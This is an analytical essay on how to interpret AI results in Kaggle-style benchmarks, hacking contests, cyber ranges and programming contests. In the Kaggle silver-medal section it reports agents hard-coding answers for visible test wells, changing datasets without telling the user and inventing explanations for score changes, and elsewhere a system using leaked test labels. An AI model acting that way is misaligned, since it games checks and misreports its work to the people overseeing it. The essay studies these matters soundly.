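Most claims about AI and Kaggle medals come from MLE-bench. To build it, Chan and colleagues started with 5,673 completed competitions, removed those run by community members, screened the remaining 586 by hand, and chose 75. They estimated that an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution to 22 of these in under two hours, excluding model training time. Another 38 would take two to ten hours, and 15 would take longer.

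An agent receives the competition's description and data, writes and runs code to train a model, and saves the model's predictions in a file. The benchmark scores the file, finds where the score would fall on the competition's old private leaderboard, and awards a medal if the place is high enough. It awards medals even for competitions in which Kaggle awarded none.

The agent's test data often differ from the data used to rank humans. Kaggle often keeps the original test answers secret, so Chan and colleagues usually set aside 10% of the public training data as a new test set. They checked that sample submissions scored similarly on the old and new sets. But some new sets are very small. In a competition on finding structures in kidney tissue, the new set has three images, compared with about ten in the original.

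Agents and humans also work under different conditions. In the benchmark's standard set-up, an agent has 24 hours and one graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory, while human teams often had weeks or months. Humans could see a score after each upload, but an agent finds out only whether its file is valid. However, agents often have newer methods.

In October 2024 the best set-up, OpenAI's o1-preview running in AIDE, won a medal in 16.9% of competitions. With eight attempts at each competition, it won at least one medal in 34.1% of them. Extra time helped less than extra attempts. OpenAI's GPT-4o, also running in AIDE, won medals in 8.7% of competitions with 24 hours for each and 11.8% with 100 hours.

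Agents, like people, varied in persistence. Two general-purpose harnesses often let GPT-4o stop early, sometimes within minutes, despite instructions to use the full day. AIDE, a harness designed for Kaggle, kept prompting it to improve its score. GPT-4o's medal rate was 0.8% in one general-purpose harness and 4.4% in the other, and the higher of these was about half its rate in AIDE. Persistence was not the only difference between the harnesses, but a low medal rate in 2024 clearly depended on the harness as well as the model.

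### From 16.9% to 76%

The highest rate reported on all 75 competitions without leaked test answers is now 76.0%, which the system in *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reached in 48 hours. The system lists the problems that might be limiting its score, tests possible solutions one at a time, and then tunes the best version. In the standard 24 hours it reached 70.7%, which equalled the previous best.

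| Agent | Main model | Time | Above median | Gold | Any medal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIDE | o1-preview | 24 hours | 29.4% | 9.4% | 16.9% |
| ML-Master | DeepSeek-R1 | 12 hours | 44.9% | 17.3% | 29.3% |
| MARS+ | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24 hours | 74.2% | 33.8% | 62.7% |
| Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 24 hours | 84.0% | 24.0% | 70.7% |
| Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 48 hours | 84.0% | 25.3% | 76.0% |

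One medal is worth 1.3 percentage points, so the system won four more medals with the extra day, 57 instead of 53. Chen and colleagues ran it only once with each time limit, so chance could explain some of that gain. The ranking also depends on which medals count, since MARS+ won gold more often than Pro² Agent but won fewer medals overall. The systems also used different hardware and different models.

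Recent agents are much more consistent than o1-preview was. *ScienceFlow* (2026) reports that its agent won a medal in at least one of three runs in 54 competitions, or 72.0%. The average for a single run was 70.2%, so extra attempts added very little. The agent reached medal-winning results within four hours in 35 competitions.

The mix of medals suggests that some of the old leaderboards have become easy to beat. Among 1,000 teams, 50 places earn bronze and only 12 earn gold, so an agent that finished at scattered places near the top would win far more bronzes than golds. But o1-preview won almost three golds for every bronze. The most likely reason is that on some tasks newer methods beat nearly everything the original entrants tried. In a competition on detecting cancer in tissue images, the first idea Pro² Agent tested scored far above the gold threshold after 1.7 hours. Competitions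 with few teams or many tied scores also add golds.

Four of the 75 competitions are easy because the files given to the agent leak the answers or enough information for a perfect or nearly perfect score. An agent that exploited all four could gain 5.3 percentage points. The Disarray system reached 77.8% in February 2026, but its developers acknowledged using leaked test labels.

### The same agents on the real leaderboards

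Kaggle still accepts late uploads to some old competitions, so researchers can check MLE-bench's medals against the original test data. *KompeteAI* (Kulibaba, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2025) did this for 15 of the easier competitions, using six combinations of agent and model. The reported percentages imply that the six won 18 medals in total under MLE-bench's grading and nine on the real leaderboards. An agent won a medal in the same competition under both in only three cases.

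This is a serious problem for the benchmark, though the counts are small and each combination ran only once. A small test set makes scores noisier, and when scores are close together, that noise can push an agent's score past a medal threshold. Data from the original training set may also be more similar to the data the agent learned from than the real test data are.

Halving the 76% would be too crude, because the agents in this check were much weaker than Pro² Agent and had only six hours. A system that usually clears the medal line by a wide margin should lose fewer medals when the test data change. But until someone repeats the check with a 2026 system, 76% is a safer measure of progress on MLE-bench than of how often AI would have won a medal on Kaggle.

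Kulibaba and colleagues also tested agents on 11 competitions from 2024 and 2025, for which humans and agents had nearly the same tools. None of the agents won a medal. Their own agent beat an average of 14% of human participants, compared with 47.6% on the older competitions. They chose recent competitions with large prizes and strong participation, so stronger fields probably explain part of the drop. The rest could be because the agents no longer had newer methods than the humans, or because the problems were less familiar to them.

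### Published winning solutions

Winners often publish how they won, and a model may have been trained on those explanations. To look for this effect, Chan and colleagues measured how familiar GPT-4o's base model was with each competition's page and most popular discussion posts, and found no correlation with its performance. They also rewrote all 75 descriptions to make the competitions harder to recognise. GPT-4o's medal rate was 8.5% with the original descriptions and 8.4% with the rewritten ones.

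The second test is less reassuring than it looks because, given the standard errors, the true drop could have been as large as about 2.4 percentage points, more than a quarter of GPT-4o's medals. The result also applies only to GPT-4o. A stronger model might remember more, use what it remembers better, or recognise a competition from the data alone.

Sculley and colleagues are more worried, because every major language model they tested knew standard Kaggle test datasets in extensive detail. They recommend treating a test as leaked as soon as anyone has shared it online, and using new competitions instead. Kaggle would benefit if people followed this advice, but the advice is still sensible for a benchmark made of old competitions. MLE-bench forbids agents from looking up solutions and disqualifies code that closely resembles popular notebooks, but neither rule can stop a model from reusing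 a winning strategy it learned in training.

The rules are also stricter than Kaggle's because they disqualify an agent for copying a notebook that others shared during the competition, which Kaggle allowed human entrants to do. An agent that reinvents a popular notebook has shown more skill than a person who copied it, although both would get the same rank.

### Agent K and the "Grandmaster level"

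In November 2024, researchers at Huawei and two universities announced that their system, Agent K, was the first to reach "Kaggle Grandmaster level". Grandmaster, Kaggle's highest title, requires five gold medals. *Large Language Models Orchestrating Structured Reasoning Achieve Kaggle Grandmaster Level* (Grosnit, Maraval and colleagues, 2024) reports that Agent K earned the equivalent of six gold, three silver and seven bronze medals.

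But a footnote explains that they added the word "level" because the count covers community and playground competitions as well as featured ones. They applied Kaggle's medal rules to competitions that had not awarded medals. The revised paper, *Kolb-Based Experiential Learning for Generalist Agents with Human-Level Kaggle Data Science Performance* (2024), reports the two groups separately. In competitions that awarded medals, Agent K earned the equivalent of four golds and four silvers, one gold short of the grandmaster requirement. It earned the equivalent of another five golds in competitions that awarded no medals. The new title refers to "human-level" performance and does not mention grandmasters.

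Grosnit and colleagues also estimated ratings for Agent K and 5,856 human competitors. Agent K was in the top 38%, behind about 2,200 people, which is hard to reconcile with grandmaster, the highest title on the site. They point out that its rating was between the first and third quartiles of the grandmasters' ratings. If so, at least a quarter of the grandmasters were also behind those 2,200 people, so the rating identifies grandmasters poorly. Perhaps some grandmasters entered a few of these competitions without trying very hard.

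A medal count also rises with the number of competitions entered. o1-preview won an average of seven golds on MLE-bench, two more than the Grandmaster title requires, but it entered 75 competitions. At its gold rate of 9.4%, winning five golds would take about 53 competitions. A person who spent three months on each, one after another, would need 13 years, while a company can run an agent on all 53 at once. The share of competitions in which an agent wins gold is therefore much more useful for estimating its ability than the total.

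### Live competitions in 2025 and 2026

A live competition avoids most of these problems, because the agent works on the real test data before anyone has published the winning solution. *CoMind* (2025) reports results for an agent whose developers uploaded its predictions to eight competitions that were still running. In one, on Chinese real estate, it ranked 43rd of 437 teams (top 9.8%), which would earn a silver medal by the thresholds above. But other teams could still overtake it before the competition ended.

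The best live results in 2026 came from people working with agents. The NVIDIA winner guided three agents, which wrote more than 600,000 lines of code and ran the 850 experiments behind the winning entry. In a three-month competition on the geology of oil and gas wells, a team that included the data scientist Andrey Lukyanenko came 93rd of more than 6,000, about the top 1.6%. The team won silver, and gold would have required about 22nd place or better.

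Agents wrote essentially all of Lukyanenko's code, but he decided what to try. *How AI agents helped me win a Kaggle silver medal* reports that Claude repeatedly tried to hard-code answers for the three test wells it could see, although Kaggle replaces them with hidden wells for the real scoring. Agents also changed datasets without telling him and confidently invented explanations for changes in the score. The 93rd place is therefore the result of agents working with a person who could catch such basic mistakes, and the same agents working alone might have finished far lower.

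## What does a rank in a hacking contest measure when most teams barely take part?

Signing up for an online capture-the-flag (CTF) contest takes a few minutes, and many teams that register never solve a puzzle. If the organiser ranks every registered team, an AI that solves even one puzzle places above all the teams that solved none.

It is easy to correct for this when the number of active teams is known. The inactive teams are all at the bottom of the standings, so removing them leaves the AI's place unchanged and only reduces the number of teams counted:

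top share among active teams = top share among registered teams ÷ share of registered teams that were active

In March 2025, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, ran AI tracks at two contests with Hack The Box, a company that hosts hacking exercises. Its report, *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, gives both counts for each contest. AI vs. Humans had 20 puzzles and lasted 48 hours. Cyber Apocalypse, a much larger annual event, had 62 puzzles that year. An agent called CAI was the best AI in both contests.

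| | AI vs. Humans | Cyber Apocalypse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Registered teams | 403 | 8,129 |
| Active teams | 158 (39%) | 3,994 (49%) |
| Best AI's place | 20th | 859th |
| Top share of registered teams | 5.0% | 10.6% |
| Top share of active teams | 12.7% | 21.5% |

For AI vs. Humans, the calculation is 5.0% ÷ 0.39, or about 13%. Palisade compared the best AI in Cyber Apocalypse with all registered teams when it concluded that the AI "outperforms 90% humans", but CAI beat about 78% of the teams that solved anything. Both figures count teams, not people, and the 8,129 teams had 18,369 members.

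The correction matters most for weak systems. Palisade's own React&Plan agent solved only two of the 62 puzzles in Cyber Apocalypse and came 3,199th. That put it ahead of 61% of registered teams but only 20% of active ones. Any team that solved even one puzzle finished in the top half of registered teams.

No standard correction would work for every contest because the active share varies so much. It was 62% at PicoCTF 2025, a contest for school students. The problem also occurs outside hacking. A ten-day data-science contest described in *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) attracted more than 400 registrations, but only 80 people, in 29 teams, made a successful submission.

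A percentile is hard to interpret unless we know how many participants were active. The security company Tenzai announced in 2026 that its AI had outperformed more than 99% of human participants across six CTF platforms. If "participants" means everyone with an account, and only one account in ten ever solved a puzzle, the top 1% of accounts would be the top 10% of active users. If it means only active users, the figure needs no correction.

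Even the active count is only a rough guide to who tried. A team that solves the easiest puzzle and leaves counts the same as one that works for five days. If half of the active teams in Cyber Apocalypse left that early, and all of them finished below CAI, then CAI was in the top 43% of the teams that kept going. The active count also leaves out teams that worked hard but scored no points, which makes the AI's percentile look worse than it should. This is a bigger problem in hard contests, where a team with no points is more likely to have tried.

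None of this changes the number of teams ahead of the AI, which was 19 in the first contest and 858 in the second.

### From 22nd to 859th without losing a point

CAI's place in Cyber Apocalypse also depends on when we look at the scoreboard. In *CAI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) report that their agent was 22nd after three hours, with 30 of the 77 flags (some puzzles had more than one). They then switched it off. The contest ran from 21 to 26 March, and by the end 837 more teams had overtaken it.

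CAI's early rank of 22nd put it in the top 0.3% of registered teams, and its final rank of 859th put it in the top 11%, although both ranks reflect the same work. The early rank mostly measures speed, and some of the teams that later overtook CAI may not have started yet. The final rank compares three hours of work by an AI with up to five days of work by humans. Neither rank shows where CAI would have finished if it had kept running.

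AI agents in other contests also had an early rank that was much better than their final one:

| Contest | Agent | Early place | Final place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI vs. Humans, 2025 | CAI | 6th after 3 hours | 20th |
| Cyber Apocalypse, 2025 | CAI | 22nd after 3 hours | 859th |
| Airbnb's contest, 2025 | Claude | 4th after 1 hour | 39th |
| Codegate finals, 2026 | KAIST's AI hacker | 7th after 4 hours | 18th |

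CAI's developers also stopped it after three hours in AI vs. Humans, so its two falls in rank show little about its limits. The Airbnb result is more informative because Claude had time to continue. Claude solved 13 of the 30 puzzles in the first hour and only two more over the next two days. If CAI had a similar limit, running it for longer in Cyber Apocalypse would not have helped much.

The simplest explanation is that these agents quickly solved the puzzles they could do and then got stuck, while the best human teams kept making progress. As a contest goes on, an AI's rank therefore depends less on how fast it solves easy puzzles and more on how hard a puzzle it can solve.

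An AI does not always start quickly, though. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (2025) describes CAI's performance in an industrial security contest run by the company Dragos. After two hours CAI had 2,900 points and the leading team had 7,300. CAI started slowly partly because several short puzzles needed human help. It then became the first entrant to reach 10,000 points, after about five and a half hours and more than 100 minutes before the team that eventually won. CAI would have seemed mediocre if judged at two hours, but the best entrant if judged three and a half hours later.

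### One missing puzzle

The number of puzzles in AI vs. Humans limited how well it could measure the best teams. According to Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025), 19 human teams solved all 20 puzzles. CAI solved 19, so it could place no higher than 20th, which is where it finished. Solving one more could have put it anywhere from 1st to 20th, depending on its speed.

The next 13 places also went to teams with 19 solutions, so speed alone separated 20th from 33rd. CAI found its last flag 30 minutes before the next AI found its own, which put it one place higher.

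Claude was in this group too. Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025) explains that it came 30th because the researcher responsible for starting it was moving into a new apartment and launched it 32 minutes late. Anthropic estimates that it would otherwise have come 22nd and beaten all the other AI teams. (Palisade's table has two AI agents above 22nd place, so the two organisations must have ranked the teams slightly differently.)

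Palisade tried to avoid a ceiling by testing its React&Plan agent on similar older puzzles and choosing a difficulty at which that agent should solve about half. In the contest, React&Plan solved 14 of the 20 puzzles, but four of the seven agents in Palisade's table solved 19 and a fifth solved 18. Palisade had set the difficulty using an agent that turned out to be much weaker than most of the AI entrants.

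A ceiling on scores hides differences between AI systems as well as between AIs and humans. CAI's developers spent about 500 hours on its design, while the individual who entered an agent called Imperturbable spent 17. Both agents solved 19 puzzles. The contest had only one harder puzzle on which a better agent could have scored higher, so the tie doesn't show that the extra time spent on CAI was wasted.

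*Cybersecurity AI* (2025), a later paper about CAI, notes that the AI scores were concentrated around 15,900 points. This was probably because the agents had nearly run out of puzzles in the contest. The paper suggests instead that autonomous agents had reached a performance ceiling on standard CTF puzzles. That explanation is much weaker, because CAI solved only 20 of 62 puzzles of the same general format at Cyber Apocalypse, held a week later.

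The choice of puzzles affected the ranks in another way. To make it easy for AI teams to enter, Palisade used only cryptography and reverse-engineering puzzles that a team could solve on its own computer. About two-thirds of those in Cyber Apocalypse required contact with other machines, which Palisade's software was not designed for. This table gives the results of the two Palisade agents that entered both contests:

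| Agent | AI vs. Humans | Cyber Apocalypse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Palisade Claude Code | 21st (top 13% of active teams) | 2,496th (top 62%) |
| Palisade React&Plan | 66th (top 42%) | 3,199th (top 80%) |

The two contests were a week apart, so progress in AI can't explain the difference. The human competitors changed too, but the agents solved only five and two puzzles in the second contest, so few that the missing software was probably the main cause. A few days of engineering might have raised these percentiles considerably.

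The AI entrants, like the human ones, were self-selected. Palisade invited nine start-ups that build AI for offensive security, and none accepted. A company that Palisade hadn't invited got in touch, and its agent, CAI, came first among the AIs. So 20th place was the best result among the few AI teams that chose to enter, and one of the companies that didn't enter may have had a stronger agent.

### Claude in seven contests

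Between February and June 2025, Anthropic entered Claude in seven hacking contests. Together, the contests are close to a natural experiment on how much an AI's rank depends on the contest it enters.

| Contest | Puzzles solved | Place | Top share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Western college defence qualifier, February | – | 10th of 28 | 36% |
| PicoCTF, March | 32 of 41 | 297th of 10,460 | 3% |
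| AI vs. Humans, March | 19 of 20 | 30th of 161 | 19% |
| Western college defence regional, March | – | 6th of 9 | 67% |
| PlaidCTF, April | 0 | – | – |
| DEF CON qualifier, April | 0 | – | – |
| Airbnb, June | 15 of 30 | 39th of about 180 | 22% |

Anthropic summarises these results by saying that Claude often placed in the top 25%, which it did in three of the seven contests. The results vary so much that PicoCTF alone would suggest Claude was an excellent hacker, and PlaidCTF alone would suggest it couldn't hack at all.

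PicoCTF started only five weeks before the DEF CON qualifier, and Anthropic released no new Claude model in that time. The main difference was the level of the contests. PicoCTF is for high-school students and includes beginner puzzles, although its hardest ones are at expert level. PlaidCTF and the DEF CON qualifier are among the most difficult contests in the world. Claude's top 3% ranking at PicoCTF also counts inactive teams. Of the 10,460 teams, 6,533 solved at least one puzzle, and Claude was in the top 4.5% of those.

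PlaidCTF shows how poorly a percentile can measure ability when a contest is too hard for the AI. Claude solved nothing, and neither did about 70% of the teams. Claude beat nobody, so it was at the 0th percentile. But all the teams on zero tied for the place just below the 30% that scored, so Claude could also be described as in roughly the top 30%. If we count only active teams, Claude drops out of the standings altogether. All three descriptions fit the same result, which shows only that Claude could not solve the easiest puzzle in the contest.

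In the two college contests, unlike the others, teams defended a network while the organisers attacked it. Claude placed 10th of 28 in the qualifier and 6th of 9 in the regional round, which is a lower percentile but could still have been an improvement. If the nine regional teams were as good as the best nine in the qualifier, 6th among them would have been about 6th of 28, or the top 21%.

The conditions also differed between the two rounds, so their results aren't a controlled comparison. In the defence qualifier, Claude worked with an outdated tool that Anthropic's researchers had given it by accident, but the attackers targeted it less aggressively than they targeted the human teams. In the regional round it had better tools and, unlike the human teams, did not have to protect physical equipment such as security cameras.

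Tools also made a difference within a single contest. At PicoCTF, Claude's score rose most slowly while a researcher was copying puzzles into a chat window by hand, and much faster once Claude could use Kali Linux, an operating system with standard security tools. Claude's 297th place therefore reflects several set-ups, and it might have finished higher if it had used the best one throughout.

Anthropic had released a new generation of models by the Airbnb contest in June, so that result may come from a different model than the earlier results. But better tools and newer models can't easily explain why Claude did so much worse in April than in March. Harder puzzles and stronger rival teams are much more likely reasons.

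### 18th of 21 at Codegate 2026

The finals of Codegate, a long-running international hacking contest in Seoul, are almost the opposite of an open contest with thousands of inactive teams. In July 2026 an AI hacker took part for the first time, working without human intervention. *Mind against machine* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) had built it with the contest's organisers and that it entered as a guest.

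*'코드게이트 2026' 성료...일본팀 일반부 우승* (김, 2026) reports that the AI came 18th in the general division. It beat three of the 20 human teams there, which puts it at the 15th percentile. In the junior division, where 20 contestants under 19 competed individually, the same AI came second. It beat 19 of them, which puts it at the 95th percentile.

Some of the gap comes from the format. The general division lasted 24 hours and the junior division 12, and a team can divide up the work in a way that an individual can't. But the strength of the competitors must explain much of the gap, because the general finalists were some of the best hacking teams in the world.

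Finishing 18th of 21 in the general final is more impressive than it sounds. The online qualifiers for the two divisions drew 3,333 people, and the general final consisted of the best 19 teams from its qualifier and the previous year's champions. Suppose that 600 teams entered that qualifier, and that none of the eliminated teams would have beaten the AI in the final. Then 18th place would put the AI in about the top 3% of the 600. If only 200 of them solved anything, it would be in the top 9% of active teams. Both team counts are invented for illustration.

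The AI did not have to qualify, so we don't know whether it would have reached the final on its own. Some human teams also used AI. 유 (2026) reports in *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* that the ability to combine several AI models was decisive for the winners.

The rankings changed a lot during the final. *KAIST AI해커 7위...수시로 순위 변경* (김, 2026), a report from the first day, put the AI in 18th place after one hour and 7th after four. A member of the organising staff said it had briefly been even higher. The champions of the previous two years were 17th after half an hour.

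Early rankings in the contest were unreliable for two reasons. Puzzles lost value as more teams solved them, so early solvers could lose points later. The staff member also said that many teams had solved puzzles but were checking their answers before submitting. An AI that submits immediately would rank too high until those teams submitted. Both effects, along with the harder puzzles that the best teams solved overnight, may help explain the AI's fall from 7th to 18th.

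The KAIST agent's rank gives only a minimum for what the best AI could do, not a rank for AI in general. The published accounts don't name the model behind it, and other agents did much better in other contests that year. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, an agent that cost $96 to run would have come second. The human field there was probably weaker than at Codegate, and choosing the best of 12 combinations of agent and model inflates the result. But the study also found that performance varied sharply between agents.

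Earlier results support this. On InterCode-CTF, an older collection of puzzles, one group of researchers reported that GPT-4o solved up to 40% of them. Another group reached 92% with the same model after working for five weeks on the software around it.

### The tests of late 2026

By December 2026, the strongest evidence about AI hacking came from tests without a human ranking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for an AI to break into. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models got through the institute's hardest range, Zero Energy, in every run they completed. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Zero Energy has stronger security than the range that an AI first completed in April, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in.

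This is compatible with 18th place at Codegate. If the KAIST agent used a model from about the same generation as GPT-5.6 Sol, both results describe AI before a large improvement. The tests also differ, since Codegate compared an AI with elite teams on separate puzzles, while the range tested whether an AI could carry out a long attack from start to finish. Nobody has published a human ranking for Zero Energy, so we can't say what share of professional hackers could have matched the models.

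The test had important limits. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had turned off the safeguards that apply to the public version. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. Twelve successes are strong evidence that it can usually solve this range, although a system with a 78% chance of success on each run would succeed 12 times in a row about one time in twenty.

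Tests like this can become too easy just as quickly as contests can. AISI had expected Zero Energy to last "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin (2026) in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that AISI's collection of shorter tasks was already too easy for the best models. The tests' designers made the same kind of mistake as Palisade did in 2025, when it based the difficulty of its puzzles on an agent that others would soon outperform.

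Contest ranks also go out of date quickly. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, the length would have grown about twentyfold between Palisade's contests and December 2026, and two models released after the estimate beat the trend. CAI's 20th place therefore helps show how contest ranks work, but it is very weak evidence of what AI can do now.

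Some tests still leave room for improvement. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% success on two of the three groups of individual tasks, where GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 94% and 85%. But GPT-6 Astra scored only 52% on the third group, which tests whether a model can avoid detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. It also failed to break into any fully hardened target.

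## Does the same rank mean the same abilities in an AI and a person?

A person at the 99th percentile in programming contests can usually do many things the contests don't test, such as working out what a colleague meant by a vague request. An AI at the same percentile may not be able to, because its abilities can be very uneven. In Irregular's tests, for example, GPT-6 Astra was much worse at avoiding detection than at other hacking tasks.

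Contest results tell us something about a person's other skills because human skills tend to go together. People who do well on one kind of reasoning test usually do better than average on others, partly because the same general ability, schooling and persistence help with all of them. If two skills both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of r, then:

expected level of the second skill = r × level of the first skill

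Someone at the 99th percentile in one skill is 2.33 standard deviations above average in it. If the correlation between that skill and another is 0.5, we would expect them to be 1.16 standard deviations above average in the other, or at about the 88th percentile. If the correlation is 0.2, we would expect them to be at about the 68th.

Researchers estimate r from people, so we can't use the formula to predict what an AI can do. Someone who trains for contests also goes to school, uses other people's software and learns to notice when something has gone wrong. But training a model on contest problems may do little to improve skills that a computer can't check.

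### A rating that forgives bad days

AtCoder's heuristic contests, whose tasks have no known perfect answer, show how a rating can hide a competitor's uneven abilities. In one, contestants wrote a program to choose 50 of 1,000 delivery orders and find a short route through them. AtCoder converts each contestant's rank into a number called a performance, which averages about 1260 for people.

*ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on 40 of these contests. In one experiment, four models had up to four hours per contest to write a program, see its scores on sample cases and improve it. OpenAI's o4-mini-high did best, with an average performance of 1520, which put it in the top 22.3% of people who had entered at least five contests. But its rating, which AtCoder's formula calculates from the same 40 performances, was 2104, in the top 11.8%.

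The rating is so much higher because AtCoder designed it to reward good results without penalising bad ones. This encourages people to try risky strategies and to enter contests even when they expect to do badly. Suppose a simplified rating averaged only the best three of ten performances. Someone who scored 1600 every time would be rated 1600, while someone with three scores of 2200 and seven of 1200 would be rated 2200, despite averaging only 1500.

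Entering more contests also helps, because each one is another chance at a high score. The rating for o4-mini-high is based on all 40 contests, while people with similar ratings had entered 27 on average.

This table compares o4-mini-high with people who had about the same rating and with a weaker group:

| | o4-mini-high | People rated 2050–2150 | People rated 1600–1700 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
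| Average performance | 1520 | 1653 | 1408 |
| Contests at 2400 or above | 5.0% | 4.0% | 0.2% |
| Contests at 2000 or above | 15.0% | 22.5% | 6.5% |
| Contests at 1600 or above | 32.5% | 56.2% | 33.9% |

o4-mini-high had excellent results about as often as people with its rating, though 5% is only two contests. It had merely good results about as often as people rated 450 points lower.

The same formula can give different ranks to two models with nearly the same average score. When Imajuku and colleagues used each model's first working program, o4-mini-high averaged 841 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 832. Gemini's results were more uneven, and its rating put it in the top 49%, compared with the top 64% for o4-mini-high.

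The two models also failed in different places. o4-mini-high's best result after four hours of improvements was 2545, in a contest where Gemini scored −70. In another contest, Gemini scored 2446 and o4-mini-high scored 791. Some of Gemini's worst scores came from programs that took 1.98 seconds when the limit was 2, and one slow run on the final tests was enough to reduce the whole score to zero. Experienced contestants normally leave a margin for this, so a person who could write such a strong program would rarely lose the whole score that way.

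### Why short contests favoured the AI

All six of o4-mini-high's performances above 2000 came in short contests, which usually last about four hours. Those six contests all suited simulated annealing, a standard method that makes random changes to a solution and keeps most of the ones that help. o4-mini-high averaged 1677 in short contests and 1307 in long ones, which last one to two weeks. People's average was about the same in short and long contests.

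A likely reason is that an AI can try many more programs in a short time. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* estimates that a person might revise their code a dozen times at most in four hours, while an AI can make about 100 revisions. Sakana's own agent, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, generated hundreds or thousands of candidate programs. People in a two-week contest have time to study a problem and find a better approach, and it is harder for an AI to match that by trying more programs.

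However, some of the models' drop from short to long contests may come from lack of time. They had at most four hours in both, while people had the full one or two weeks in the long ones. Still, more time might not have helped much on every problem, since o4-mini-high's score on at least one long problem barely improved during its four hours.

Sakana's agent also entered two live contests in 2025. An early version came 154th in the first (top 16%), and the agent came 21st of more than 1,000 in the second (top 2%). The second contest was short and suited simulated annealing, so its result alone would have made the agent look much better than it was. OpenAI's system has since won AtCoder's two-day heuristic final, so an AI no longer needs a four-hour limit to do well in this kind of contest.

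### Equally hard for people, but not for an AI

In *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming*, Alarifi and Alam (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 three problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics. They had the model write the instructions in nine styles and ran each version nine times, which gave 81 scores per problem.

| IOI problem | Average contestant | GPT-5.5 |
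| --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner Challenge (2022) | 38 | 67 |
| Message (2024) | 37–38 | 31 |
| Migrations (2025) | 37–38 | 25 |

The three problems were about equally hard for people, but GPT-5.5's average ranged from 25 to 67 points across them. A forecaster who saw only the results on the first problem would have placed it close to the gold medallists, who averaged about 77. On each of the other two, it scored less than half as many points as the gold medallists.

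These averages can't show that GPT-5.5 was much more uneven than a human contestant. An average over more than 300 people will be steady even if each of them is very uneven, because they do badly on different problems. A fair test would compare the spread of GPT-5.5's scores with the spread of each contestant's scores on the same problems. The averages do show that we can't judge how hard a problem will be for an AI from how hard it was for people.

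GPT-5.5 also scored lower on each newer problem. All three problems were public before its training data ended, but it may have seen more discussion of the oldest one because that had been online longest. With only three problems, we can't separate this possible effect from the effects of other differences between them.

The human scores came from much easier conditions. Contestants had five hours for three problems and up to 50 submissions for each, while GPT-5.5 submitted one answer with no feedback. The wording of the instructions also affected GPT-5.5's scores, but less than the choice of problem did. On Prisoner Challenge, its average score ranged from 58 with the worst wording to 79 with the best, which described the task as a competition against other solvers. With the best wording, GPT-5.5 slightly outscored the gold medallists on that problem, but developers entering a real contest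 would have had to choose that wording without knowing the scores.

Alarifi and Alam also cite LiveCodeBench Pro, a 2025 study by olympiad medallists, as evidence that people still had an advantage in programming contests. It found that the best models at the time solved none of the hardest problems, which human experts could solve. The medallists attributed the models' high scores to precise coding and tool use rather than better reasoning.

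This was useful evidence in mid-2025, but it quickly went out of date. OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems at that year's university world finals, and the following July another OpenAI system solved two problems that no AtCoder finalist solved. A test of an AI's weaknesses can become outdated within months, whereas a person's mix of skills usually changes slowly.

### Do contest winners do better work?

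Contest scores predict some kinds of human work. Agarwal and Gaule studied the careers of International Mathematical Olympiad contestants and found that each extra point was associated with 2.6% more mathematics papers and 4.5% more citations. If those percentages compound, the seven points for solving one more problem would be associated with about 20% more papers and 36% more citations.

This difference is substantial, especially since all these people had already qualified for the olympiad. The score doesn't necessarily cause the later success. It may help someone get into a better university, but the same ability and interest in mathematics probably help with both contests and research.

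Programming seemed to provide a counterexample. Peter Norvig, then a director of research at Google, said in a talk that winning programming contests was a negative predictor of job performance there, but he later said that the correlation had disappeared when more data came in. People still repeat the original remark, which he had explained by suggesting that contest winners were used to working fast, while more reflective programmers did better at work.

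Even a lasting negative correlation would not have shown that contest skill makes people worse at their jobs, because hiring can create one. Suppose job applicants have scores from 1 to 5 for speed at solving puzzles and from 1 to 5 for careful work. All 25 combinations are equally common, so the two skills are unrelated. A company hires everyone whose scores add up to at least 8:

| Speed score of those hired | Their possible scores for care | Average |
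| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 4, 5 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 3, 4, 5 | 4 |

Speed and care now have a correlation of −0.5 among the employees, because slower applicants were hired only if they were very careful. If the job depends mainly on care, the fastest puzzle-solvers will look like the worst employees because the company gave speed too much weight when it hired, not because speed made them worse at the job.

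So we should be careful about studying transfer in preselected groups. With AI, we can avoid much of this problem by giving the same model both kinds of task.

### Code that a maintainer would accept

Contest problems specify exactly what a program must do, as do many coding benchmarks. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example, is to write a faster version of existing software. The instructions list the features to leave out and require the new version to run 5,000 times as fast as the original. Software work often starts with a much vaguer request.

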